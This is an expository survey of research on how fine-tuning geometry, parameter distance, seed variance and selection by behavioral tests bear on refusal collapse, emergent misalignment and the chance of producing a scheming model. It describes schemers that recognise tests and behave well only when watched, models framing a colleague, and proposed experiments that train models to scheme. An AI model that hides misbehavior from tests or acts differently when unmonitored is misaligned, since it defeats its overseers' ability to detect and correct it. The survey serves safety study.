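Researchers have studied the geometry of refusing harmful requests more closely than that of any other safety property. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken refusal. This is surprising at first, because a model can change in so many directions. In a space of 3 billion dimensions, a random step has on average only about a three-millionth of its squared length inside any given set of 1,000 directions. If refusal depends on a similarly small set, fine-tuning on an unrelated task should almost always miss it.

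Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning steps are not random and that curvature can bend their path towards the sensitive directions. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, which makes the loss of safety a second loss with its own stiff directions. Their theory has three conditions:

1. A small number of directions account for nearly all the curvature of the safety loss.
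2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. As the model moves, the gradient turns towards them.

Write g for the fine-tuning gradient and t for training time. For very small steps, the model's displacement is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second need not. The displacement into them then grows as t², and the harm grows with the square of the displacement. If λ is the lowest curvature among the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the path bends into them, the loss of safety early in training is at least proportional to

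λγ²t⁴

An example with two parameters shows how this works. Let x be progress on the new task and s a shift in a safety direction, with the fine-tuning loss

L = −x − 0.1·x·s

and the safety loss 50s², which has a curvature of 100. At x = s = 0, the fine-tuning gradient has no component along s. As x grows, increasing s starts to help with the task, so s grows roughly as 0.05t². The safety loss is about 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse after a quiet start.

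Springer and colleagues describe this kind of degradation as inevitable only for a model that meets all three conditions. They also assume, for simplicity, that the original model is perfectly optimized for safety. Their argument depends mostly on the third condition, which they did not check because it would have required too much computation.

They did find evidence for the first condition. In two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, a few directions dominated the curvature, which they estimated from 100 safe responses. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, training on bad medical or risky financial advice moved the models further in these sensitive directions than training on most of the harmless datasets did, and led to more harmful answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the larger model's harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on 100 mathematics problems and to 3.65 after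 training on bad medical advice. The link between movement and harmfulness was unclear with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which training on bad medical advice moves the weights directly along the safety directions from the first step, without the path bending. The overlap measure uses only the total change in the weights, so it is the same for a straight path and a curved one with the same start and end points.

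### What happens to refusal in practice

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared safety with other abilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For refusals in the Llama model, the stiffest direction of each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the total curvature measured over the 64 stiffest directions. For science questions the average was 27%, so refusal depended on fewer directions.

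The researchers gave each model extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned all of its parameters on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows each model's compliance with harmful requests alongside its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
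|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, MMLU score | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, MMLU score | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |

Refusal collapsed after only 25 updates (five passes through the 100 examples in batches of 20). Knowledge also declined, especially in the Llama model, but at first much less than refusal did. After the same 100 examples, the scores of the two models' science-trained versions on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and from 96.1% to 91.4%.

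The collapse didn't require examples that conflicted with safety training. When the researchers chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, the Llama model still complied with 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% for random examples.

The curvature measurements suggest that the stiffness of safety can change with training. Safety training on a larger set of 10,000 examples lowered the largest safety eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the curvature in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage of processing, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

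The rise in curvature may partly result from the collapse rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. If a single score determines whether a model refuses, and it refuses with probability p, that gradient is 1 − p. Its square is 0.0001 when p is 99% and 0.25 when p is 50%. The estimate therefore falls as a model learns to refuse and rises as it stops refusing, even if it processes the request in the same way.

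Other evidence for their conclusion doesn't depend on curvature. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought its harmful compliance back to 0%. Starting the Llama model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to about 35%, so the model evidently still recognized many harmful requests.

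The fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, so the loss does not constrain whether the model refuses them. But 25 updates are far too few for random drift to explain the change. One plausible cause is that every ordinary example shows the model complying with a request, which makes compliance more likely in general.

Honest behavior that later training doesn't test could erode in the same way, but scheming wouldn't necessarily replace it. Refusal can disappear through a small change in how a model starts its answers, whereas a model that lost its honesty would still need a long-term goal, and a chain of reasoning connecting that goal to training, to become a schemer.

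### The missing measurement for scheming

No one has measured the stiffness of a scheming disposition. The nearest result concerns emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a flat direction that would explain why this misalignment appears so easily. The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and eight directions in parameter space, taken from the weight changes in three models that had become misaligned.

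Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, while along a degenerate direction it rises with a higher power. Nadaf found an exponent of 2.001 along the misalignment directions and 2.002 along random ones, and measured 4.00 on a test case built to have an exponent of 4. The misalignment directions also had about seven times the total curvature of the random ones.

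This counts against the idea that misalignment spreads along directions where the model's behavior hardly changes. But Nadaf did not run the same test on directions taken from harmless fine-tuning. Any kind of fine-tuning may favor directions that affect behavior strongly, and then the extra stiffness would have nothing to do with misalignment. Blocking the eight directions in a new fine-tuning run also lowered the share of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so fine-tuning can probably produce the same behavior in other ways.

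A comparable study of scheming could go as follows:

1. Starting from one checkpoint, train several models to scheme and several others on harmless tasks, using the same amount of training.
2. For each model, take the change in its parameters and scale it to length 1. Call this direction v.
3. Compute the curvature vᵀHv under the loss of ordinary training, and again under a loss that includes situations where the model believes no one is watching.
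4. Compare the scheming directions with the harmless ones and with random directions.
5. Measure the slope along v as well, since curvature alone doesn't reveal whether anything pushes the model that way.

The researchers would need to do this at both the original checkpoint and the schemers, because a valley can be wider at one end than the other.

None of this requires writing out the full Hessian, which would have more than 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) describes the standard shortcut of multiplying the Hessian by a single vector, which takes time proportional to the number of parameters. One such product, with v as the vector, is enough to compute the curvature along v.

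Reward is harder to measure precisely than a supervised loss. If a model succeeds on 80% of its tasks, estimating its average reward to within about 0.001 takes around 160,000 sampled answers. A curvature estimate needs at least three such averages, one at the model's current weights and one on either side of them, so a nearly flat direction would be hard to distinguish from a perfectly flat one.

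The Kimi K2.6 experiment would be a good first test. Its reward should be nearly flat between a model that complies regardless of monitoring and one that complies mainly when watched, while a loss that also scored unmonitored episodes should rise steeply. If the method recovered that known difference, researchers could then use it where they don't know whether reward is flat.

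## How far training moves the parameters and how far away a different disposition lies

The distance between two networks limits how high the barrier between them can be. Suppose both are minima with the same loss, a distance d apart, and the curvature along the straight line between them never exceeds λ. Within a distance s of either end, the loss can rise by at most ½λs², and every point on the line lies within d/2 of one end. The barrier is therefore no higher than

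λd²/8

If λ is 100, networks 0.02 apart have a barrier of at most 0.005, which is a small obstacle for gradient noise. For networks 1 apart, the limit is 12.5, which rules out very little. So a high barrier can't separate an honest model from a schemer very close to it, though one might separate it from a more distant schemer.

### Steady and random travel

Random steps mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them typically take a network only about 100 step lengths from where it started, while 10,000 steps in the same direction take it 10,000 step lengths away.

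Adam moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026, *How Low Can You Go*). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 steps can therefore move a parameter by about 0.001 if they all have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.00003 if their signs are random.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared the two kinds of movement in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on four tasks in turn, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. Each step of evolution strategies scores 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that earned more reward. Nearly all of this movement is random, because scores from 30 copies give very little information about the best direction in a space with 4 billion dimensions.

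With their settings, the random part of each step has a length of about 8.7. A hundred steps in one direction would have covered 870, but after 100 steps the model was 87 from its starting point. After 400 steps it was 173 away, so four times as many steps doubled the distance, as in a random walk. GRPO moved the model by only 1.0 on the first task and 1.8 over all four. Even so, the two methods performed about equally well. On an arithmetic puzzle, for instance, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. The researchers found no significant barrier on the straight line between the final models.

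The random walk went further because it moved in billions of directions at once. As a side effect, evolution strategies lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the score rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Evolution strategies can also drift in directions that leave the probabilities of the sampled answers unchanged, whereas GRPO's gradient noise cannot move the parameters in those directions.

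Gradient-based reinforcement learning seems to push weights fairly steadily. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over time, so an R² of 1 would mean a perfectly straight path. R² was near 0.8 for most weights, compared with about 0.4 in supervised fine-tuning. The supervised figure is weak evidence of any steady push, since a line fitted to a pure random walk has an average R² of about 0.44.

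The push also weakens with time. In one model that *PRISM* (2026) tracked for 960 steps, the attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. Under a constant push they would have covered 42% by then, and in a random walk 65%. Extrapolating from the first few hundred steps would therefore overestimate how far a long run moves the parameters.

### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

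The straight-line distance between two networks' weights can be a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. For example, a small network that multiplies its input by x and then by y computes the same function at (x, y) = (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1), although these points are about 3.1 apart. The point (1, 0) is only 1 away from (1, 1), but there the network outputs zero for every input.

KL divergence measures the change in a model's outputs instead. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible answers y, it is

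KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y))

If a model goes from choosing two answers equally often to choosing them 60% and 40% of the time, the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new is about 0.02. For a small parameter change d, the KL divergence is roughly ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher matrix, so a step of a given length produces the most divergence in stiff directions, where F has large eigenvalues.

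Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) tested which measure best predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They taught a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and checked how well it still recognized clothing. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total absolute change in the weights accounted for 34%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

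KL divergence can also miss differences in behavior, because it depends on the prompts used to measure it. If a model changes its behavior on only one prompt in 10,000, and the divergence there is 10, the average is only 0.001. A schemer and an honest model could be almost identical by this measure on training prompts and very different on others.

Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closest to the original model in KL divergence. With a pass-or-fail reward, the closest perfect policy is the old one restricted to its successful answers. In the earlier example, the model uses strategy A in 20% of its answers and strategy B in 10%, and fails in the rest. The closest perfect policy uses A two thirds of the time and B one third, and its divergence from the old policy is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. A policy that always uses B has a divergence of 2.3,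 and one that always uses a strategy now found in one answer in a million has a divergence of 13.8.

The proof treats training as a series of projections that keep the ratio of A to B fixed, as the replicator equation does. But in the softmax model, training goes past the closest policy and ends with A alone, at a divergence of 1.6.

### How far each stage moves a model

In 2018 and 2019, theorists proved that very wide networks can fit their training data while their parameters barely change. Under the scaling they assumed, each weight in a layer of n neurons moves by only about 1/√n of its initial size, or a thousandth for a million neurons. Such small changes are enough because their effects on the output add up. These results describe the pretraining of language models poorly, because a network trained this way learns no new internal features.

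*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how far each training stage moves the parameters of real language models. It also computes each update's leverage, which is the KL divergence the update causes, to second order, divided by the divergence a random change of the same size would cause.

| Stage | Movement, as share of weight norm | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
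| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Direct preference optimization | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

The pretraining figures cover two late stretches in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The weights moved by more than a third of their total size, but the outputs changed no more than they would after a random move of the same size. This fits the idea that much of the late movement is drift along sloppy directions.

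Reinforcement learning moves the weights hundreds of times less, but in directions that affect the outputs much more. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so an update with a leverage of 700 changes the outputs about as much as a random change 26 times as large. Behavior may therefore change noticeably even when the weights move only a short distance.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

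*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Repeating two training runs while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced almost identical models.

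Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight changes only after it has moved by about 0.00006. If the training program keeps a more precise working copy and takes steps of 10⁻⁶, movement in a constant direction changes the stored weight after about 60 steps, while a random walk typically needs about 3,700. The format may hide most of the random movement. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

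An update can change every weight and still get most of its effect from a simple pattern. The simplest is a rank-1 matrix, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries, but a rank-1 change to it can be described with only 10,000 numbers.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the update of each weight matrix into rank-1 parts and kept only the largest, scaled up to the size of the whole update. On average, the resulting models had about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were nearly full-rank, which is compatible with this result because the smaller parts can be present without contributing much to reasoning. These tests covered reasoning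 benchmarks, so a change of disposition could still lie in the removed parts.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left a weight matrix's principal directions, the input patterns it amplifies most, almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them. In five runs from the same model with different data and methods, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. When the researchers rotated parts of a model without changing its function, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in those layers. This suggests that the starting network largely determines which weights change.

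Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by a limit on how much each update changes the outputs, which tightly restricts movement in stiff directions but barely restricts it in sloppy ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning favors low-curvature directions, but they used principal directions as a proxy for high-curvature ones. Shiromani computed the curvature of the outputs directly and found it hundreds of times higher along reinforcement learning updates than along random ones. Updates may well avoid the principal directions, but that doesn't show that they move through flat regions, where a disposition could drift freely.

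### The smallest changes that alter behavior

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest update that improves mathematical reasoning. Their method fixes a few random patterns of change across the whole network and trains only the strength of each. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

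Part of that gain may come from the form of the answers, because in a second set-up the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% afterwards. But averaged over six mathematics tests, training only 13 numbers still gave about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Kulkarni and colleagues matched or exceeded GRPO's gains by training up to four numbers, using a search that only scored candidate settings. They found these settings within the distance that GRPO could have covered, so better settings lay nearby, even along randomly chosen patterns.

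Misalignment can also follow from very small updates. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehavior, even with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small trained addition to a frozen model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 10.4% of general questions with rank-1 adapters and 7.4% with rank-8 adapters. Training all the parameters on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers, but training them on bad medical advice produced about 22%. Training more parameters does not seem to make broad misalignment more likely.

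A model may even become harmful in general more easily than in one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if a parameter change of a given size reduces the training loss more.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's harmfulness is

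3g + m·z

where g is a general tendency, m is a tendency specific to medicine, and z is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Both tendencies start at zero, and training on bad medical advice requires a harmfulness of 1 when z is 1. The shortest move is to g = 0.3 and m = 0.1, a distance of 0.32, and gradient descent takes it. Harmfulness on all other questions then rises to 0.9. Confining the change to medicine requires g = 0 and m = 1, which is about three times as far away.

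Zhang and colleagues looked for better-behaved solutions by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including restarts and cycles. No run had meaningfully better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

A schemer resembles the narrow case, because it has to behave well under some conditions and badly under others. If conditional behavior usually requires a larger parameter change, the nearest misaligned model would be openly misaligned rather than scheming. The required change is smaller if the model already has a strong internal signal for the condition. In the example, replacing m·z with 10m·z would put the narrow solution only 0.1 away. A model that already distinguishes tests from real use might therefore need only a small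 change to treat them differently.

### Whether small changes build anything new

These results might mean that very different dispositions lie close together in parameter space, so that training could easily build one from another. Or they might mean that small updates only activate behavior the model had already learned in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest something like this second explanation for mathematics, where the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as longer answers.

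For emergent misalignment, the evidence favors the view that fine-tuning switches on a disposition the model already has. Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a misaligned persona and added it to a model without the harmful fine-tuning, leaving the weights unchanged. This model showed misaligned behavior more often than the fine-tuned version. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment entirely, while blocking a random pattern had no effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also produced broad misalignment by adding activity to a model, although adding it in later layers had almost no effect.

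Stopping the weights from changing along the directions that produce this pattern made almost no difference, much as blocking Nadaf's eight misalignment directions had barely helped. If many small weight changes can each switch on a disposition, it would be hard to prevent that disposition by blocking any one of them.

The misalignment is also less stable than some early results implied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase it almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Small updates can shift how a model answers without giving it a lasting new motive.

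How far training must move the parameters to produce a schemer depends on how much of what a schemer needs is already there from pretraining. If pretraining has built most of the strategic reasoning, a model that writes out its thoughts might need only a stronger habit of reasoning about how training will affect its goals. A small update could then be enough, and training would not have to pass through a long sequence of useless intermediate networks.

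If scheming needs machinery that the model lacks, the experiments with tiny updates give little reason to think it is nearby in parameter space. Twenty-six bytes, which can store 26 letters of plain text, are enough to select among abilities a model already has but hardly enough to specify a new system of goals and plans. Larger updates can specify more, but on a plateau, reward still would not guide training toward the missing machinery. The Kimi K2.6 experiment is consistent with this reading, since in most settings the control model did not learn to comply mainly when watched.

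Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise similar models, one of them without text about deception or the oversight of AI. They could then train both to scheme using adapters of increasing size, and record the smallest adapter that produces scheming and how much it changes the outputs on ordinary prompts. If scheming mostly reuses mechanisms formed in pretraining, the model trained on filtered text should need a much larger change. If both models need similar changes, that would suggest either that these mechanisms are easy to form or that other text also produces them.

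## How much the outcome varies between training runs

If chance can affect which disposition training produces, runs that differ only in their random seed should sometimes end with different dispositions. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Variation between seeds also matters because developers can train several networks and keep the one they like best, without needing a path through parameter space from the others to that one.

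### Twin runs

Kwok and colleagues tested how sensitive training is to tiny changes. They trained an image classifier up to some point, made two copies and slightly altered the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order. Copies trained this way without the alteration ended up identical, so the alteration caused any difference between the final networks.

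Changing a single weight in one of two identical networks at the very start of training was enough to create a barrier on the straight line between the two trained networks, even though the change was smaller than the random errors that ordinary hardware introduces. Changes made only 125 steps into a 25,000-step run (0.5% of training) led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only changes about a tenth the size of the network's initial weights produced a barrier.

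Reordering one twin's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barriers. Twins with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal activity, so they probably computed different things. A curved path of low loss may still have connected them. A wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate made training less sensitive to alterations, but alterations at the start still produced barriers.

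Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a classifier on images from 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on a different set with ten classes. Alterations up to 1% of the size of the initial weights produced no measurable barrier between the two copies, even when made at the beginning of fine-tuning. The copies still ended about 39.4 apart after the smallest alteration and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger, so networks can move far apart in parameter space and stay in the same basin.

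But more pretraining does not always add stability. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five language tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint led to the highest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics. They suggest that a model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

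Chance in the first 125 steps comes too early to determine directly whether the model becomes honest or a schemer. It could still influence which features the network builds, and so which dispositions are easy to reach later. The results for BERT and OLMo are consistent with chance also having some effect during fine-tuning, when the model already has most of its abilities.

### Equal scores, different rules

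Older experiments on BERT show how such differences can affect behavior. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

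The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. The models had scored nearly the same on ordinary sentences, which suggests that ordinary sentences seldom reveal the shortcut.

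Some untested behaviors were similar across runs. The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the special test's six main categories. On passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers," all 100 runs made the same mistake at least 96% of the time, though training had never directly tested this behavior. Untested behavior can therefore depend on the seed or follow reliably from the model and data.

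McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looked for them by measuring the loss along straight lines between the weights of the fine-tuned models. Barriers were low between models that relied on the word-matching shortcut and between models that avoided it, but high between the two groups. Barrier height alone was enough to sort models into groups, and a model's group predicted which shortcuts it used much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

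They also followed models during training on a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models near the boundary between groups moved into the larger group, whose models handled changes in word order better. Models near the centre of either group moved even closer to that centre. So more training did not bring the runs together, although it should have if noise could easily move a model from one group to the other.

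The comparison is imperfect evidence for the drift view because ordinary test scores also differed between the groups, so the strategies may not have been equally good under the training loss. The shortcuts are also far simpler than scheming.

### Language models pretrained from different seeds

All of McCoy's runs started from one pretrained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much pretraining itself varies, using 50 runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds. There were only two outliers, both at the largest size, and they were the only runs whose loss had suddenly spiked.

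Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Between models trained with different seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance alone produced 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small are unsure about many questions, so much of the disagreement may come from near-guesses rather than from different strategies.

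Some abilities did depend on the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 50 runs to find out when each model learned to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in its prompt. Some of the smaller models never did. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, at different times but earlier on average than the smaller models.

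The ability appeared suddenly, when several attention heads had learned patterns that work together. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words affect the next prediction. To repeat the pattern, the model needs one head that looks at the previous word and another that finds what to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the ability appeared and put them into the model from just before. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could.

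Here training built an ability from complementary parts, perhaps because each part also helped with other predictions. This is relevant to the objection that training cannot build something whose parts are useless separately. In the larger models, chance affected when the ability arose but not whether it did. If the reasoning behind scheming developed in the same way, differences between seeds in small models would overstate how much large models vary.

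*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests why small models vary between runs. Their capacity is limited, so learning one ability leaves less room for others, and the initial weights and data order influence which ones they learn. The paper predicts that near the scale at which an ability first appears, runs should split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. An average over seeds would hide this split. For example, an average cheating rate of 50% could mean that every run cheats half the time, or that half the runs always cheat and the rest never do.

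### Seeds and misalignment

The studies closest to scheming are on emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. They scored the models' completions of neutral sentences from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version in the five models where the difference was statistically significant for at least one seed. An asterisk marks differences that were not significant.

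| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34* | 1.00 |

Both seeds moved every model in the table in the same direction, although Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as inconsistent in the last three models. The seed therefore seems to have changed how misaligned a model became more than whether it became misaligned. It also affected the timing, as the last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other.

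Part of the apparent variation between runs comes from measurement. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments comparing learning-rate schedules, misalignment increased as training loss fell, so how thoroughly a model learned the bad advice in its training data mattered more than which schedule it followed. Some runs were more aligned than runs with a higher training loss, but the largest such gap shrank steadily as the researchers evaluated the models on more answers.

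Seed studies of reinforcement learning are rarer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with three kinds of reward and three seeds for each. When they compared runs over the same number of steps, a reward for exactly correct answers gave the worst results with every seed, so differences between seeds did not outweigh the effect of the reward. The experiment measured the model's ability and did not examine its motives.

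The reinforcement learning results on dispositions are mixed. In the Alice and Bob experiment, all five seeds led to the policy that training rewarded. But the two 7-billion-parameter models that Golechha and colleagues trained on hackable coding tasks differed widely in how often they framed a colleague. Reward separated Alice from Bob but did not directly concern framing a colleague. The results are therefore consistent with chance mostly affecting behavior that reward doesn't test, but two runs are too few to establish this.

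Training with only a few seeds will usually miss a rare outcome and can miss a common one. If half of all runs produced some disposition, two runs would both lack it a quarter of the time. Ten runs without a schemer would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with schemers in about a quarter of all runs. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same level would take about 300 runs with no schemers.

### Choosing among finished networks

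Even a rare outcome can matter if developers train many networks and then favor it without knowing. Suppose 1% of runs yield a schemer and the runs are independent. The chance that 20 runs include at least one schemer is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Now suppose the developers discard every model that fails a behavioral test. Schemers pass 95% of the time because they usually recognize the test and know what the developers want. Other models pass 50% of the time, since many of them have small flaws and do nothing to hide them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a surviving model is a schemer:

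odds after the test = odds before × (schemers' pass rate / others' pass rate)

The odds start at 1 to 99, and each test multiplies them by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If the tests are independent, the results are as follows.

| Tests passed | Schemers among survivors | Runs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.9% |

These figures are illustrative assumptions, but they show that selection can make schemers much more common without changing any network's parameters. The barrier between honest models and schemers affects how the 1% arose, but not this selection step.

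Such strict selection needs many candidates. With 20 runs and five tests, there is about a 45% chance that no model survives. If the developers deploy a random survivor whenever there is one, they deploy a schemer about 11% of the time. The tests also have to be independent. If a model that passes one test always passes the other four, the share of schemers among the survivors stays at 1.9%.

Under the same formula, selection lowers the share of schemers whenever they pass less often than other models. Suppose schemers pass a test 30% of the time, perhaps because they can't tell it from real use, and other models pass 90% of the time. One test then lowers the share of schemers from 1% to about 0.3%, and five independent tests lower it to about 0.004%. A plain test of ability would also lower their share if strategic reasoning made them slower or less accurate, but would otherwise leave it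 unchanged.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for using selection in this protective way. In its example, 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. If the developers throw away every model that fails and try again with another idea, the final model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalize failing the test during training, the chance probably stays at about 10%, because the example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close in parameter space to a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent can make that small move, while rejection only chooses among models that training has already produced.

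The post concedes that selection helps little if aligned models are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as the others to pass the tests, selection raises their share to only about 2%. Developers also use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, so real selection is less like random sampling than the example suggests. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to a sharp division between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and the reply argues that some are better used in training and others kept for testing.

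How strongly selection acts also depends on how much of the difference in scores between runs is real rather than due to the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT model with 1,000 of a larger one. For the smaller model, the best 15% of runs on one set of examples did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set. The standard deviation of measured error rates was 0.80 points, but that of the true error rates was an estimated 0.21 points, so real differences made up only about 7% of the variance. For the larger model, they made up about 86%. If scheming slightly raised a model's score, picking the top scorer would barely favor schemers among runs of the smaller model but could noticeably favor them among runs of the larger one.

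### How many candidates developers have

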